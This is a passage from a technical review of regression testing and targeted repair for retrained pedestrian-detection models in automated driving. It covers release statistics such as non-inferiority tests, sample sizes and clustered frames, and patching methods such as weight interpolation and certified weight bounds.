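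Simulation can respond to the candidate's actions and produce rare conditions on demand. In its collision-avoidance tests, Waymo (2022) compares its system with earlier software versions and with a model of an unimpaired human driver who always watches the danger.

A detector may behave differently on simulated images than on real ones. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) reviews 40 studies of camera perception, but only three cover detecting pedestrians or other vulnerable road users. Developers who test a slice mostly in simulation should therefore check some results against real footage.

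Developers can also run the candidate in vehicles on the road without letting it control them, a practice often called shadow mode. According to NVIDIA, Tesla's network made predictions this way while the car was driving. Shadow mode exposes the candidate to the conditions the fleet encounters, including those missing from the test set. But because the candidate doesn't control the vehicle, nobody sees what its errors would have caused.

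The footage also has no labels at first. Labelling it afterwards is easier than detecting objects live, because later frames can reveal what a distant shape was, and engineers can use networks that are too slow for a vehicle. These larger networks also make mistakes, so agreement with them does not prove that a detection is correct. The one that Zhu and colleagues used to label footage had an average precision of 45% on people, compared with 17% for the small network in the vehicle. Average precision reflects both missed people and false alarms.

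Each method leaves gaps that another can partly fill. Waymo uses twelve criteria to decide whether its system is ready, and says no metric or method can evaluate safety on its own.

### Deciding which tests to run first

Developers usually have time to run every test that uses recorded, labelled images. The small detector in *AdaptAV* takes about 5 milliseconds per image, so it can process an hour of video in about nine minutes. Simulation, track tests and new labels take more time or money, so the order in which developers do them matters.

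Conventional tools rerun only the tests that depend on changed code, which doesn't help after retraining because retraining can affect every test. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025) reviews testing for systems built on ROS, a common robotics framework, and covers test selection for both ordinary software and driving simulations.

Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, instead predict which slices have got worse. After a change to a language-model agent that repairs software, they run a few representative tasks from each slice and compare the agent's logs with the old version's. They then rank the slices by the estimated change in failure risk. This method ranked regressed slices higher than a random order did on every dataset and testing budget. But random order is a weak baseline, and a detector produces no comparable log of actions.

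Predicting which individual examples will regress may be harder. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined language models on multiple-choice, mathematics and programming tasks and found no signal that consistently predicted which correct answers would become wrong after an update. A ranking is therefore more useful for deciding which tests to run first than which to omit.

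### Finding slices that nobody has defined

The suite can reliably detect losses only on slices that someone has defined, although the random sample may reveal a few others. To find more, engineers can look for patterns in the inputs on which the incumbent and candidate models disagree.

Engineers run both versions on a large amount of unlabelled footage and match the boxes the two versions predict. A third network converts the image around each object into features, and a clustering algorithm groups objects with similar features. Engineers then calculate how often the versions disagree within each cluster. The rate matters more than the count, because common objects produce most of the disagreements. In the invented example, wheelchair users account for 36 of the 546 disagreements, but the versions disagree on 18% of wheelchair users, compared with 5.2% of other pedestrians.

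Annotators then label a sample from each cluster with a high disagreement rate, since disagreement does not show which version is right. Among the wheelchair users, 28 of the 36 disagreements are losses. Someone has to describe what the objects in a cluster share and collect new examples that fit the description. With many clusters, some will look bad by chance, so a slice should join the suite only if the loss also appears in the new examples.

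Grouping inputs by similarity alone can put successes and failures in the same slice. Muse and colleagues compared two standard clustering methods with a search that also favoured slices on which the model mostly succeeded or mostly failed. The search produced slices with much more consistent results, and the inputs within them were at least comparably similar. But it used only the old version's results, so a new weakness could be spread across several slices. Clustering the inputs on which the old and new versions disagree avoids this problem.

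There is little direct evidence on how well this works in driving perception. Hüger suggests using disagreement between model versions to help choose which frames to examine, but the published experiment ranked frames by slice weights alone.

The method also cannot find people whom both versions miss, because the versions do not disagree about them. Comparing both versions with a larger offline network can recover some of these people, but not those that the larger network also misses.

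## How much test data does it take to rule out a regression?

A slice can look unharmed only because it has too few examples to show a regression. The amount of data needed depends mainly on the size of the loss that matters and on how often the two model versions differ. Ruling out a loss also takes more data than detecting one.

### Testing on the flips

When the incumbent and the candidate run on the same inputs, the inputs that both get right or both get wrong do not show which version is better. McNemar's test (1947) therefore uses only the flips, the inputs that exactly one version gets right. If neither version were better on the slice, a flip would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The p-value is the probability that, under this assumption, the flips would split at least as unevenly as they did.

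In the invented example, the 200 wheelchair users had 28 negative flips and 8 positive ones. A fair coin tossed 36 times would split at least that unevenly, in either direction, with a probability of about 0.001, so chance is a poor explanation for the loss. If the slice had only 50 people, with 7 negative flips and 2 positive ones, recall would still fall by ten points. But the p-value would be about 0.18, so the loss would not be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

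Testing both versions on the same people also saves data. The variance of the difference between two scores is

Var(candidate) + Var(incumbent) − 2 Cov(candidate, incumbent)

and the last term is large when the versions tend to fail on the same inputs. For the invented detector, testing each version on a separate sample would take about twice as many pedestrians per version for the same precision. For wheelchair users, on whom the versions agree less often, it would take about one and a half times as many.

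### Detecting harm and ruling it out

A test can miss a loss because the sample is too small. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, makes this point about hypothesis tests in general. If the rule were to release the candidate unless a test finds a significant loss, the slice of 50 would pass despite losing ten points of recall. A slice of five people could never fail, since even five losses and no gains give a p-value of 0.06.

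A non-inferiority test passes a candidate only if the data show that its loss is within the tolerance. Zhang and colleagues compare three release rules. In these rules, D is the observed change on a slice, ε is the tolerance, and σ is the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in D. For a 5% error rate, z is about 1.64.

| Rule | Release the candidate if |
|---|---|
| Point estimate | D ≥ −ε |
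| No detected harm | D + zσ ≥ −ε |
| Non-inferiority | D − zσ ≥ −ε |

More uncertainty makes the second rule easier to pass and the third harder. A team could therefore get more candidates released under the second rule by testing them less. Suppose the true loss is 20 points, the tolerance is 5 and the standard error is 10. The candidate would then pass the second rule 56% of the time and the third less than 0.1% of the time.

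Zhang and colleagues also simulated a candidate model tested on 32 slices, with 512 examples per slice and a tolerated loss of 2 points. One slice had a true loss of 2.2 points, while the other 31 improved by 8. Over 20,000 trials, the no-detected-harm rule released this candidate 99.7% of the time, the point estimate 40.9%, and the non-inferiority test 2.6%, which is within the test's 5% limit.

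The loss was only 0.2 points beyond the tolerance, so 99.7% is close to the worst case, and the no-detected-harm rule would block candidates with larger losses more often. But adding slices weakened the rule. With a single slice, it released the harmful candidate in 92.7% of trials. The rule divided its 5% false-alarm allowance among the slices, so with 32 slices it needed much stronger evidence of harm to block a release.

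### Requiring every slice to pass

Statisticians often use a stricter threshold for each test when they run many of them. The FDA guidance explains why this matters when success on any one measure would be enough to call a drug effective. If each measure has a 2.5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one false success is about 5% for two independent measures and 22% for ten.

But if a candidate has to pass the non-inferiority test on every slice, a harmful candidate has at most a 5% chance of being released, no matter how many slices there are or how their results are correlated. A harmful candidate has at least one slice where the loss exceeds the tolerance, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing the test there. Requiring it to pass on the other slices too cannot raise that chance.

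Testing more slices also gives a good candidate more chances to fail. In another of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the candidate was truly one point better on every slice. With 512 examples per slice, it passed 96.0% of the time when there was one slice, 69.4% when there were eight, and 23.9% when there were 32. With 2,048 examples per slice, it passed in every trial, even with 32 slices.

An unnecessary correction can make a good candidate much less likely to pass. When Zhang and colleagues divided the 5% limit by 32, the pass rate for the good candidate with 512 examples per slice fell from 23.9% to zero. Without the correction, correlation between slices raised the pass rate, which reached 95.7% when the results on all 32 slices rose and fell together.

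### The number of examples per slice

Zhang and colleagues derive a sample size per slice that gives the test a power of at least 1 − β, where power is the probability that a good candidate passes on all K slices.

n ≥ (W² / 2γ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(K/β))²

Here α is the error limit and W is the width of the range of possible score differences. The difference is −1 for a negative flip, 1 for a positive flip and 0 otherwise, so W is 2. The margin γ is the distance between the candidate's true change and the largest tolerated loss. If the tolerance is five points and the candidate's true change is zero, γ is 0.05.

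With that margin, 20 slices, a 5% error limit and 80% power, the calculation is

n ≥ 800 × (√ln 20 + √ln 100)² ≈ 12,024

That is about 240,000 labelled examples in total if the slices do not overlap. The number of slices has a modest effect on how many examples each slice needs, as a single slice would still need about 7,200. The margin matters much more because the formula squares it.

Meeting this bound is sufficient but not necessary, because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any scores in the range and so doesn't reflect how rarely the versions differ. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) gives an approximate formula that uses the variance of the difference instead. If gains and losses are equally common, that variance is the share of inputs that flip. The table applies both formulas to 20 slices, using the invented example's flip rates of 5.5% for all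 pedestrians and 18% for wheelchair users.

| Margin | Zhang and colleagues' bound | Approximation, 18% flips | Approximation, 5.5% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12,000 | 1,100 | 350 |
| 2 points | 75,000 | 7,100 | 2,200 |
| 1 point | 300,000 | 28,000 | 8,700 |

The invented regression suite had 2,000 people in most slices and a tolerance of two points. If the candidate truly matches the incumbent, 2,000 people are nearly enough to rule out a regression larger than that tolerance when 5.5% of results flip between the two models, but far too few when 18% do.

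Exact tests can need even less data when the candidate shows no negative flips. If its true loss were three points or more, at least 3% of inputs would be negative flips, and the chance of seeing none in 99 examples would be at most 0.97⁹⁹, or 4.9%. A team that finds none in 99 examples can therefore rule out such a loss at the 5% level. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 6,658 examples just to reduce the uncertainty to three points. However, a single negative flip in the 99 would mean collecting more data.

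Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiments on real data. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, treated each of the ten digits as a slice and set a tolerance of three points. The release test had only 35 to 37 examples of each digit. To pass, a candidate needed an observed gain of about 38 points on every digit, which was impossible because the incumbent was already more than 90% accurate.

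All ten runs kept the incumbent, including five in which further training raised average accuracy. A candidate that only matched the incumbent would not have passed even a more efficient test. Even with a true loss of three percentage points, a sample of 36 would contain no negative flips about a third of the time. Keeping the incumbent avoids a new regression but leaves the weakness that retraining was meant to fix.

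### Frames from the same drive

These calculations assume independent examples, but driving data come in clusters. If the candidate misses a person in one frame, it will probably miss the same person in the next. Suppose a slice has 2,000 images, made up of 100 frames of each of 20 people, and the score differences for any two frames of the same person have a correlation of 0.5. A standard formula divides the sample size by

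1 + (100 − 1) × 0.5 = 50.5

so the 2,000 images provide about as much information as 40 independent ones.

Hong and colleagues simulated the effect of ignoring clusters, using datasets of 50 to 200 clusters with 100 to 300 observations each. When all observations in a cluster were strongly correlated, intervals that ignored the clustering contained the true score only about 20% to 45% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. The error was smaller when the correlation weakened as observations got further apart, as it might over a long drive.

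The remedy is to add up the results within each cluster and estimate the uncertainty from how much the cluster totals vary. Intervals calculated this way contained the true score 91% to 96% of the time, and were more reliable with more clusters. For a driving test, the safest choice of cluster is the largest unit within which results could be related, such as a whole drive.

Hong and colleagues also used their method to plan a non-inferiority test with a tolerance of 0.01 on the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of detections that are correct. In their simulated example, reaching 80% power required 7,200 observations in 72 clusters, and reaching 90% required 10,000 in 100 clusters. Collecting more frames from the same few drives would add much less information than recording new drives.

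### Using the same test data again

Developers run a regression suite on every candidate, so each new candidate is another chance for a harmful one to pass by luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated a team with 2,048 test examples and 100 candidates, all with a loss slightly beyond the tolerance. The test kept each candidate's chance of passing below a 5% limit. But when the team tested all 100 on the same data and released any that passed, it released a harmful candidate in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% limit by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

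The candidates' results were independent in the simulation. A hundred versions of the same network would tend to pass or fail together, so the risk would probably be lower in practice. A team can avoid the correction by choosing its best candidate on separate development data and testing only that one.

Testing candidates one after another creates a further problem, because developers can use each result to design the next candidate. Over many rounds they may fit the model to quirks of the test set without intending to. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculate how much larger the test set must be to allow for this. If developers see only whether each of H candidates passed, there are 2^H possible sequences of results, and each could lead to different models. The guarantee has to cover all of them, which requires

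n = ln(2^H / δ) / (2ε²)

labels, where ε is now the permitted error in measured accuracy and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. The table shows the labels needed to measure accuracy to within one point with 99.99% reliability.

| Use of the test data | Labels |
|---|---|
| One model | 46,000 |
| 32 models, with results hidden from the developers | 63,000 |
| 32 models, with pass or fail shown after each | 157,000 |
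| 32 models, with a new test set for each | 2,000,000 |

Reusing a test set therefore takes far fewer labels than replacing it every time, provided the set is large enough from the start. Renggli and colleagues' software counts how often a team has used a test set and signals when the planned number of uses has run out and a new set is needed. Developers can then use the old set for development. The software also uses common test conditions, such as a limit on how many predictions may change, to reduce the number of labels needed by up to a factor of 100.

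Allowing for every possible sequence of results is often too cautious, because successive versions of a model resemble each other. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, developed tests that account for this similarity. When a candidate passes, its share of the error allowance also goes to later tests. In their experiments, these methods approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods while still controlling the rate of bad approvals.

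All of these guarantees depend on limiting what developers see of the test data. A team has to study individual failures in its regression suite to repair them, so it needs a separate set of examples for the release decision.

### Losses that build up over several releases

A model can get worse over successive releases even if every release decision is correct. Medical researchers call the equivalent problem in drug trials biocreep. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how a slightly inferior treatment could pass a non-inferiority trial and then become the standard of comparison for the next one.

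Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for models that support diagnosis in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured sensitivity (recall) and specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly identified as healthy), with a tolerance of five points on each. In one simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse switched with each new model. In another, the models improved at first, then alternated between periods of decline and improvement.

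The table gives the average sensitivity of the final approved model over 50 runs. Specificity was within half a point of sensitivity in every case.

| Each candidate compared with | Gradual decline (starts at 78.8%) | Rise, then ups and downs (starts at 69.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first model | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every model approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

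Feng and colleagues designed their first simulation to cause bio-creep, and comparing candidates only with the last approved model allowed a loss of about seven points in it. The same policy did best in the second, more realistic simulation. Comparing only with the first model prevented the gradual decline but allowed later versions to lose much of what earlier ones had gained. Comparing with every approved model worked well in both simulations.

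That policy can lower average sensitivity because a candidate has more tests to pass. When each proposed model was four points better than the last approved one, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% under the strict policy and 77.1% when candidates were tested only against the latest model.

The strict policy also assumes that the data come from the same distribution throughout. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such policies control errors only if this holds. This assumption fails when a driving fleet expands to new cities or enters winter. Developers would then have to rerun the older versions on current data, since their old scores may no longer be a fair comparison.

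### Labelling only the disagreements

Labels are often the main cost of a larger test. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, reduces this cost by using the fact that two versions with the same answer must both be right or both be wrong. Their difference in score on that input is zero, whatever the label turns out to be. The overall change in error rate is therefore

Δ = E[D × A]

where E is the average over all inputs, D is the candidate's error minus the incumbent's (1, 0 or −1), and A is 1 if the versions disagree and 0 if they agree.

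The error rate cannot rise by more than the share of inputs on which the two versions disagree. If unlabelled data show that they disagree on less than 1% of inputs, the candidate's error rate cannot be more than one percentage point higher, and no labels are needed. If they disagree more often, annotators label a random sample of the disagreements. They weight each label by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that the sample represents all the disagreements. The statistical limits remain valid however often the team checks them, so it can stop as soon as the result is clear.

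Balachandran tested the method on updates to classifiers of text, documents and images, with a tolerance of one point. Of 1,672 audits of harmless updates, 56% needed no labels. In the 163 audits where the versions disagreed on more than about 1% of inputs, the median audit needed 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling every input until the result was clear. The method raised an alarm on 651 of 660 test streams in which an update had increased the error rate by at least two points, and it raised no false alarms.

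The share of audits that needed no labels would probably be much lower for a retrained perception network. Most of the audited updates changed only a classifier's final layer, and the harmless ones typically changed almost no predictions. Yan and colleagues' two ImageNet networks had the same design but disagreed on 10.4% of images. In Balachandran's own tests on fine-tuned language models, disagreement reached 31%. The method still saves labels at these rates, but it saves fewer as disagreement grows.

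Slices are harder to audit this way, partly because the method needs a lot of unlabelled data. In a pilot with a tolerance of two points, the method passed 98.2% of harmless updates within 20,000 inputs, without using labels. If wheelchair users are 2% of pedestrians, finding 20,000 of them would require searching through a million pedestrians. The system would also have to recognise wheelchair users without annotators.

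Balachandran judges each slice separately and divides the error allowance by the number of slices. In Balachandran's tests with eight slices, this method found 89.3% of the deliberately degraded slices. Zhang and colleagues don't divide the allowance because they make only one decision, about the candidate as a whole.

The method can also cover a series of updates by dividing one error allowance among them. This limits the chance of wrongly certifying an update. Balachandran argues that it rules out bio-creep, but a correctly certified update can still be worse than the model it replaces by almost the full tolerance, so small losses can add up over successive updates.

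Object detectors pose a more basic problem, because two versions almost never produce exactly the same boxes. Counting every small shift as a disagreement would remove most of the saving, but ignoring small shifts would break the guarantee, since a shift of even one pixel can turn a match into a miss. Balachandran extends the method to scores that change gradually with a model's output, but this doesn't cover matches decided by a threshold, which change abruptly.

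An audit could avoid this problem by checking a simpler output, such as whether the detector reports anyone in the vehicle's path. Two versions of the detector can agree exactly on a yes-or-no answer, so the guarantee would hold for that answer, but it would not cover errors in a person's position that leave the answer unchanged.

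## Can a weak slice be repaired without disturbing the rest?

Blocking a harmful candidate model leaves the original weakness in place, so researchers have looked for ways to repair one weakness without changing other behaviour, an approach they call model patching. Some methods change the training images, some give each condition its own output layer, and others limit how much the weights can change. The experiments all used image or text classifiers, and several report side effects only as averages.

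### Training on translated images

A classifier should give the same answer when only an irrelevant part of an image changes, such as the background. *Model Patching* (Goel, Gu and colleagues, 2020) describes CAMEL, a two-stage method that trains for this directly. One of the tests uses Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, where most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water.

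In the first stage, CAMEL trains an image-translation network called a CycleGAN to turn landbirds on land into landbirds on water and back, and does the same for waterbirds. In the second stage, a classifier trains on the original and translated images with the loss

L = L_robust + λ L_consistency

For L_robust, CAMEL takes the highest loss among each class's subgroups and averages it over the classes. This is a variant of group DRO, which takes the highest loss over all groups at once. L_consistency penalises the classifier for changing its answer with the background, and λ sets how much that matters. For each image, CAMEL makes one version per subgroup and calculates m, the classifier's average predicted probabilities over those versions. The penalty is then

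½ × [average of KL(version, m) + KL(original, m)]

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. If the classifier gives "landbird" a probability of 0.9 on the land version and 0.5 on the water version, the average in the first term is about 0.10.

The table shows accuracy on each subgroup of Waterbirds.

| Subgroup | Share of training images | Standard training | Group DRO | CAMEL |
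|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | 98.9% | 94.5% | 90.8% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 75.1% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 72.7% | 88.2% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 95.0% | 92.4% | 89.6% |

CAMEL raised accuracy on the two weak subgroups by 15 and 17 points, but lowered it on the two strong ones by 8 and 5. Average accuracy still rose from 86.3% to 90.9%, because the test set has each type of bird equally often on land and on water. If the test set had the same mix as the training set, the average would have fallen from 96.8% to 90.5%. A driving team that tested on ordinary traffic could therefore measure a large regression after this kind of repair.

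Results on photographs of faces followed the same pattern. Accuracy at recognising hair colour rose from 60.0% to 83.5% for blond men but fell from 98.1% to 91.1% for blonde women. In a test with handwritten digits, however, accuracy improved to about 98% for all four subgroups. Standard training had reached at most 87% on any of them, so all four had considerable room to improve.

Goel and colleagues also patched a skin cancer classifier that had learned to associate coloured bandages with benign lesions. Accuracy on malignant lesions rose from 65.6% to 78.9%. But the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the classifier's scores separate malignant from benign lesions, stayed at 92.5%. Part of the gain may therefore have come from labelling lesions malignant on weaker evidence, which would also cause more false alarms.

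Generated images can be faulty. Romiti, Inskip and colleagues found in *RealPatch* (2022) that the CycleGAN often removed the bird when it changed the background from land to water. A similar fault in a detector's training set would leave a label where a pedestrian had been erased.

RealPatch avoids this by pairing each image with a real one. A pretrained network first converts every image into a list of features. A simple classifier then estimates each image's propensity score, the probability that it belongs to one group (such as birds on water) rather than the other. The method can discard images with extreme scores, which are unlikely to have a good match. It pairs each remaining image with the one in the opposite group whose features are closest. The final classifier trains with the same robust loss as CAMEL, plus a penalty for giving different answers to the two images in a pair.

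The paired images do not always have the same correct answer. In the face experiment, matched photographs often had the same hair colour, but when they did not, the penalty pushed the classifier towards giving both the same answer.

Accuracy on the worst subgroup of faces rose from 55.3% with standard training to 84.8% with RealPatch. The robust loss alone reached 83.0%, so matching added less than two points. On Waterbirds, matching added 1.3 points, less than the variation between runs. As with CAMEL, strong subgroups lost accuracy, which fell from 98.8% to 87.8% for men who were not blond. Romiti and colleagues acknowledge that every method they tested, including the baselines, lowered accuracy on some subgroups to raise it on the worst one.

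On photographs of two animal species from two wildlife cameras, RealPatch narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups from 19.7 to 11.4 points, mostly because the stronger subgroups got worse. Accuracy on the worst subgroup rose by only 1.3 points, while accuracy on one combination of species and camera fell from 92.2% to 80.4%.

CAMEL's results are uncertain too. When Romiti and colleagues reran it on Waterbirds, worst-subgroup accuracy averaged 76.8% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 18 points, compared with the published 89.1%. They used different data splits and found the original procedure somewhat unclear, so the rerun does not refute the published figure.

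### A separate output layer for each kind of shift

Training one classifier to ignore several shortcuts can fail if the remedies conflict, as when style transfer made watermarks more prominent. Li and colleagues, who built the UrbanCars dataset, designed Last Layer Ensemble to keep the remedies separate. All images pass through the same network up to the last layer, which has several versions. One version trains on unaltered images, and each of the others trains on images with one kind of alteration, such as a swapped background. Another small layer, the selector, learns to recognise which alteration an image resembles, and its output sets the weight each version gets when the model is used.

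On UrbanCars, the method reduced the background gap to 2.1 points, the object gap to 2.7, and the gap when both cues are misleading to 5.9. Subtracting each gap from accuracy on the training mix gives accuracy on the corresponding kind of image. The last row is calculated from the other rows and each kind's share of the training mix.

| Images | Standard training | Last Layer Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
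| Training mix | 97.6% | 96.7% |
| Only the background misleads | 82.3% | 94.6% |
| Only the object misleads | 86.4% | 94.0% |
| Both mislead | 28.4% | 90.8% |
| Neither misleads | about 99% | about 97% |

The loss of about two points on ordinary images is small compared with the gains, but it could still make the model fail a release test with a strict tolerance.

Much of the ensemble's benefit comes from the selector. On ImageNet, adding a watermark to every test image lowered the standard model's accuracy by 25.4 points and the ensemble's by 6.2. When Li and colleagues removed the selector and averaged the output layers instead, the drop was 17.8 points. On unaltered images, the full ensemble was almost as accurate as the standard model (76.25% compared with 76.39%).

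Developers do not have to label the shortcuts in each image, but they must know which shortcuts exist and be able to simulate a change in each one. This is feasible for darkness or rain. It is harder when the cause of a weakness is unknown, because the selector can only choose among existing output layers, and none will have been trained for that cause.

### Interpolating between the old and new weights

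A simpler repair is to fine-tune the model for the weak slice and then undo part of the change. Each weight becomes

θ(α) = (1 − α) θ_old + α θ_new

where θ_old is its value in the incumbent, θ_new is its value in the retrained model, and α is between 0 and 1. The result is a single network that takes no longer to run than the original.

This helps only if the target slice keeps more of its gain than the other slices keep of their loss. In the invented detector, retraining raised recall at night from 80% to 90% and lowered recall for wheelchair users from 90% to 80%. If both changed in proportion to α, setting it to 0.5 would give 85% on each, halving both the gain and the loss. Because networks are not linear, a much better result is possible, such as 88% at night and 89% for wheelchair users, but developers have to test for it.

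*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) interpolated weights to keep a model accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images after fine-tuning. In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022), Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues used the technique to repair specific weaknesses. They fine-tuned CLIP on nine tasks where it did poorly, including recognising traffic signs, and chose α using validation data from both the target task and ImageNet. Accuracy rose by 15 to 60 percentage points on the target tasks and fell by less than one point on ImageNet.

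That small average loss could still hide a serious regression. A one-point drop in accuracy on ImageNet's validation set means 500 more misclassified images, enough to cover every image in ten categories.

Patching CLIP on one dataset also improved its accuracy on a related dataset in seven of eight pairs. For example, patching on one traffic-sign dataset raised accuracy on another from 50.6% to 69.8%. But patching on one set of satellite images lowered accuracy on another from 71.0% to 69.7%, even though both sets show similar scenes. A team should therefore check slices close to the repaired one as well as general performance.

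Ilharco and colleagues found that interpolation could match the trade-offs from stopping fine-tuning early or penalising movement away from the old weights, but it did not improve on them. Its advantage is that it takes less compute, since a team can try many values of α after a single fine-tuning run.

The technique worked better on larger models, and better on vision transformers than on ResNets. Repeated repairs were harder. When Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller version of CLIP on the nine tasks one after another, average performance on the new tasks and ImageNet fell by 4.6 points. When they also interpolated after each task, the average rose by 11 points instead, but some forgetting remained. Training on all nine tasks together worked best.

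#### Negative flips

*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023) measured how interpolation affects negative flips in text classifiers. The classifiers sorted virtual-assistant requests, banking questions and news articles. Each update added either examples of existing categories or new categories, and the updated model started from the old weights and trained on both the old and new data.

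Interpolating between the old and new weights cut negative flips by up to a factor of three. In all but one experiment, some mixture of the two reduced negative flips significantly and matched the accuracy of a model retrained on all the data, within the uncertainty over ten training runs. A small loss of accuracy could therefore remain. The datasets were small. One update added 500 training examples to an existing 1,000, and another added 180 to 120.

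Two refinements reduced negative flips further. One estimates how strongly each weight affects the old model's predictions and keeps the most influential weights closer to their old values. The other retrains the model several times with different random seeds, averages the weights, and then interpolates towards the old model. This second method also reduces the random variation that makes otherwise identical training runs produce different predictions.

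#### When two models can be mixed

Two networks can have the same design and give the same answers, but averaging their weights can still produce a network that gives wrong ones. Suppose network A has two internal units. Unit 1 reads input x, unit 2 reads input y, and the network outputs unit 1 minus unit 2, or x − y. Network B swaps the units, so unit 1 reads y, unit 2 reads x, and the output is unit 2 minus unit 1, which is also x − y. If the weights are averaged, both units read (x + y) / 2 and both output weights become zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

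Zhang and colleagues therefore require the weights to match in meaning as well as in name and shape. They suggest starting with models that share an ancestor, such as an incumbent and a version fine-tuned from it, but this does not guarantee that every mixture will work. A candidate trained from scratch would usually be a poor choice.

If the two models' weights are too incompatible to average, developers can average the models' outputs instead. *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction* (2024) describes both approaches. Averaging outputs works even when corresponding units are in different positions in the two networks, but the vehicle would have to run both networks on every image.

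Zhang and colleagues also consider a separate α for each block of layers. In an invented case with eight slices, changing the first block improves seven slices but harms the eighth, while changing the second helps all eight. If no slice may lose more than one point, a single α can be at most 1/6, and the average gain is 1.9 points. With separate values, developers can apply the full change to the second block and 37.5% of the change to the first, which raises the average gain to 6.7 points. They constructed this case to show the possible advantage and do not claim that fragile abilities in real networks are located in particular layers.

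### Editing a few weights or adding a module

Changing only a few weights may seem less likely to cause side effects, but every image still passes through them. A simple edit shows the difficulty. Suppose a layer multiplies a list of features by a matrix W, and an engineer wants the features k to produce the output v instead of Wk. Adding

(v − Wk) kᵀ / (k · k)

to W does this exactly. For any other image, with features q, the layer's output then changes by

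(v − Wk) × (k · q) / (k · k)

The edit leaves that image unaffected only if k · q is zero, meaning that the two feature vectors do not overlap. A pedestrian at night and one at noon will probably share many features, so an edit made for the first would also affect the second.

Ilharco and colleagues describe earlier work on such local edits. Some researchers trained a second network to make them, and Santurkar and colleagues developed a way to rewrite a classifier's prediction rules to remove a specific failure, such as reliance on a misleading cue. These methods target particular inputs or rules, whereas a weak slice may contain thousands of varied images.

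Schumann and colleagues also tested two lighter forms of fine-tuning. BitFit adjusts only the constants that a network adds at each layer, and IA³ adds a small set of numbers that rescale the network's internal signals. Neither combined high accuracy with few negative flips as well as interpolation did, so training only a few weights evidently does not limit how many predictions change.

Adding a module with a switch can limit changes to other slices more firmly. If the original network stays frozen and the module runs only when the switch is on, the output cannot change while the switch is off. Suppose engineers add a night module to the invented detector, and the switch wrongly turns on for 2% of the 8,800 pedestrians in the other slices. At most 176 of them can become negative flips, so total recall outside the night slice can fall by no more than two points. Most of those 176 could still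 be wheelchair users in shadow, so the team would also have to check how often the switch wrongly turns on in each slice.

The approach suits conditions that the vehicle can recognise independently of the detector, for instance with a light sensor. It is less useful for detecting wheelchair users, because a camera-based switch would have to recognise the same people the detector tends to miss.

### Certified limits on the weights

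None of these repairs guarantees that performance on the other slices will hold, so all of them need testing afterwards. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) instead calculate in advance how far each weight can move without risking a stated property, such as at least 90% accuracy on an earlier task. Any later training that keeps the weights within those limits preserves the property, whatever data or algorithm it uses.

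The method gives each weight a range and calculates the range of possible outputs. Suppose a unit outputs 2a + b, where weight a ranges from 0.9 to 1.1 and weight b from −0.6 to −0.4. The output must then lie between 1.2 and 1.8. If the answer is correct whenever the output exceeds 1, it is correct for every allowed combination of weights. Repeating this calculation through all the layers gives the worst possible accuracy on a set of examples.

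An optimisation procedure widens the allowed range for each weight as far as it can while keeping worst-case performance on the protected slice acceptable. Developers can then retrain for the new task, moving any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest limit. For example, if a weight has an upper limit of 1.1 and training changes it to 1.3, they reset it to 1.1. To protect several slices, they can calculate ranges for each slice and keep the weights within all of them.

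As the optimisation continued, it tended to widen the ranges of weights that hardly affected the output, while weights needed for the next task stayed nearly fixed. The widest ranges were therefore not the most useful, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues save several sets of ranges during optimisation and choose the one that works best on the new data.

Protecting performance on the rest of the data can also prevent the repair. In one test, a network learned handwritten digits two at a time and had to tell all of them apart. When its weights were confined to basic certified ranges, it reached 20% accuracy on the second pair. Using some data from the second pair to decide which weights needed more freedom to change raised this to 73%, although results varied widely between runs. A team repairing a known slice would normally have such data.

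The certified networks were small. The digit classifier had two convolutional layers with eight channels each, followed by one dense layer. For colour photographs, the researchers used ResNet-18 but certified and updated only its final layers. In tests with language models, they certified a single layer on top of a frozen model's features. The calculated output ranges become too loose in deeper networks, which can leave the early layers with almost no freedom to change.

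Computing time was modest at this scale. Training on two tasks involving digits took 43 seconds, including 13 seconds to calculate the ranges. Ordinary training took 16 seconds, and InterContiNet, an earlier certified method, took 70 seconds.

Small slices also weaken the guarantee. With 95% confidence, the allowance for sampling error that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use is

√(ln 20 / 2N)

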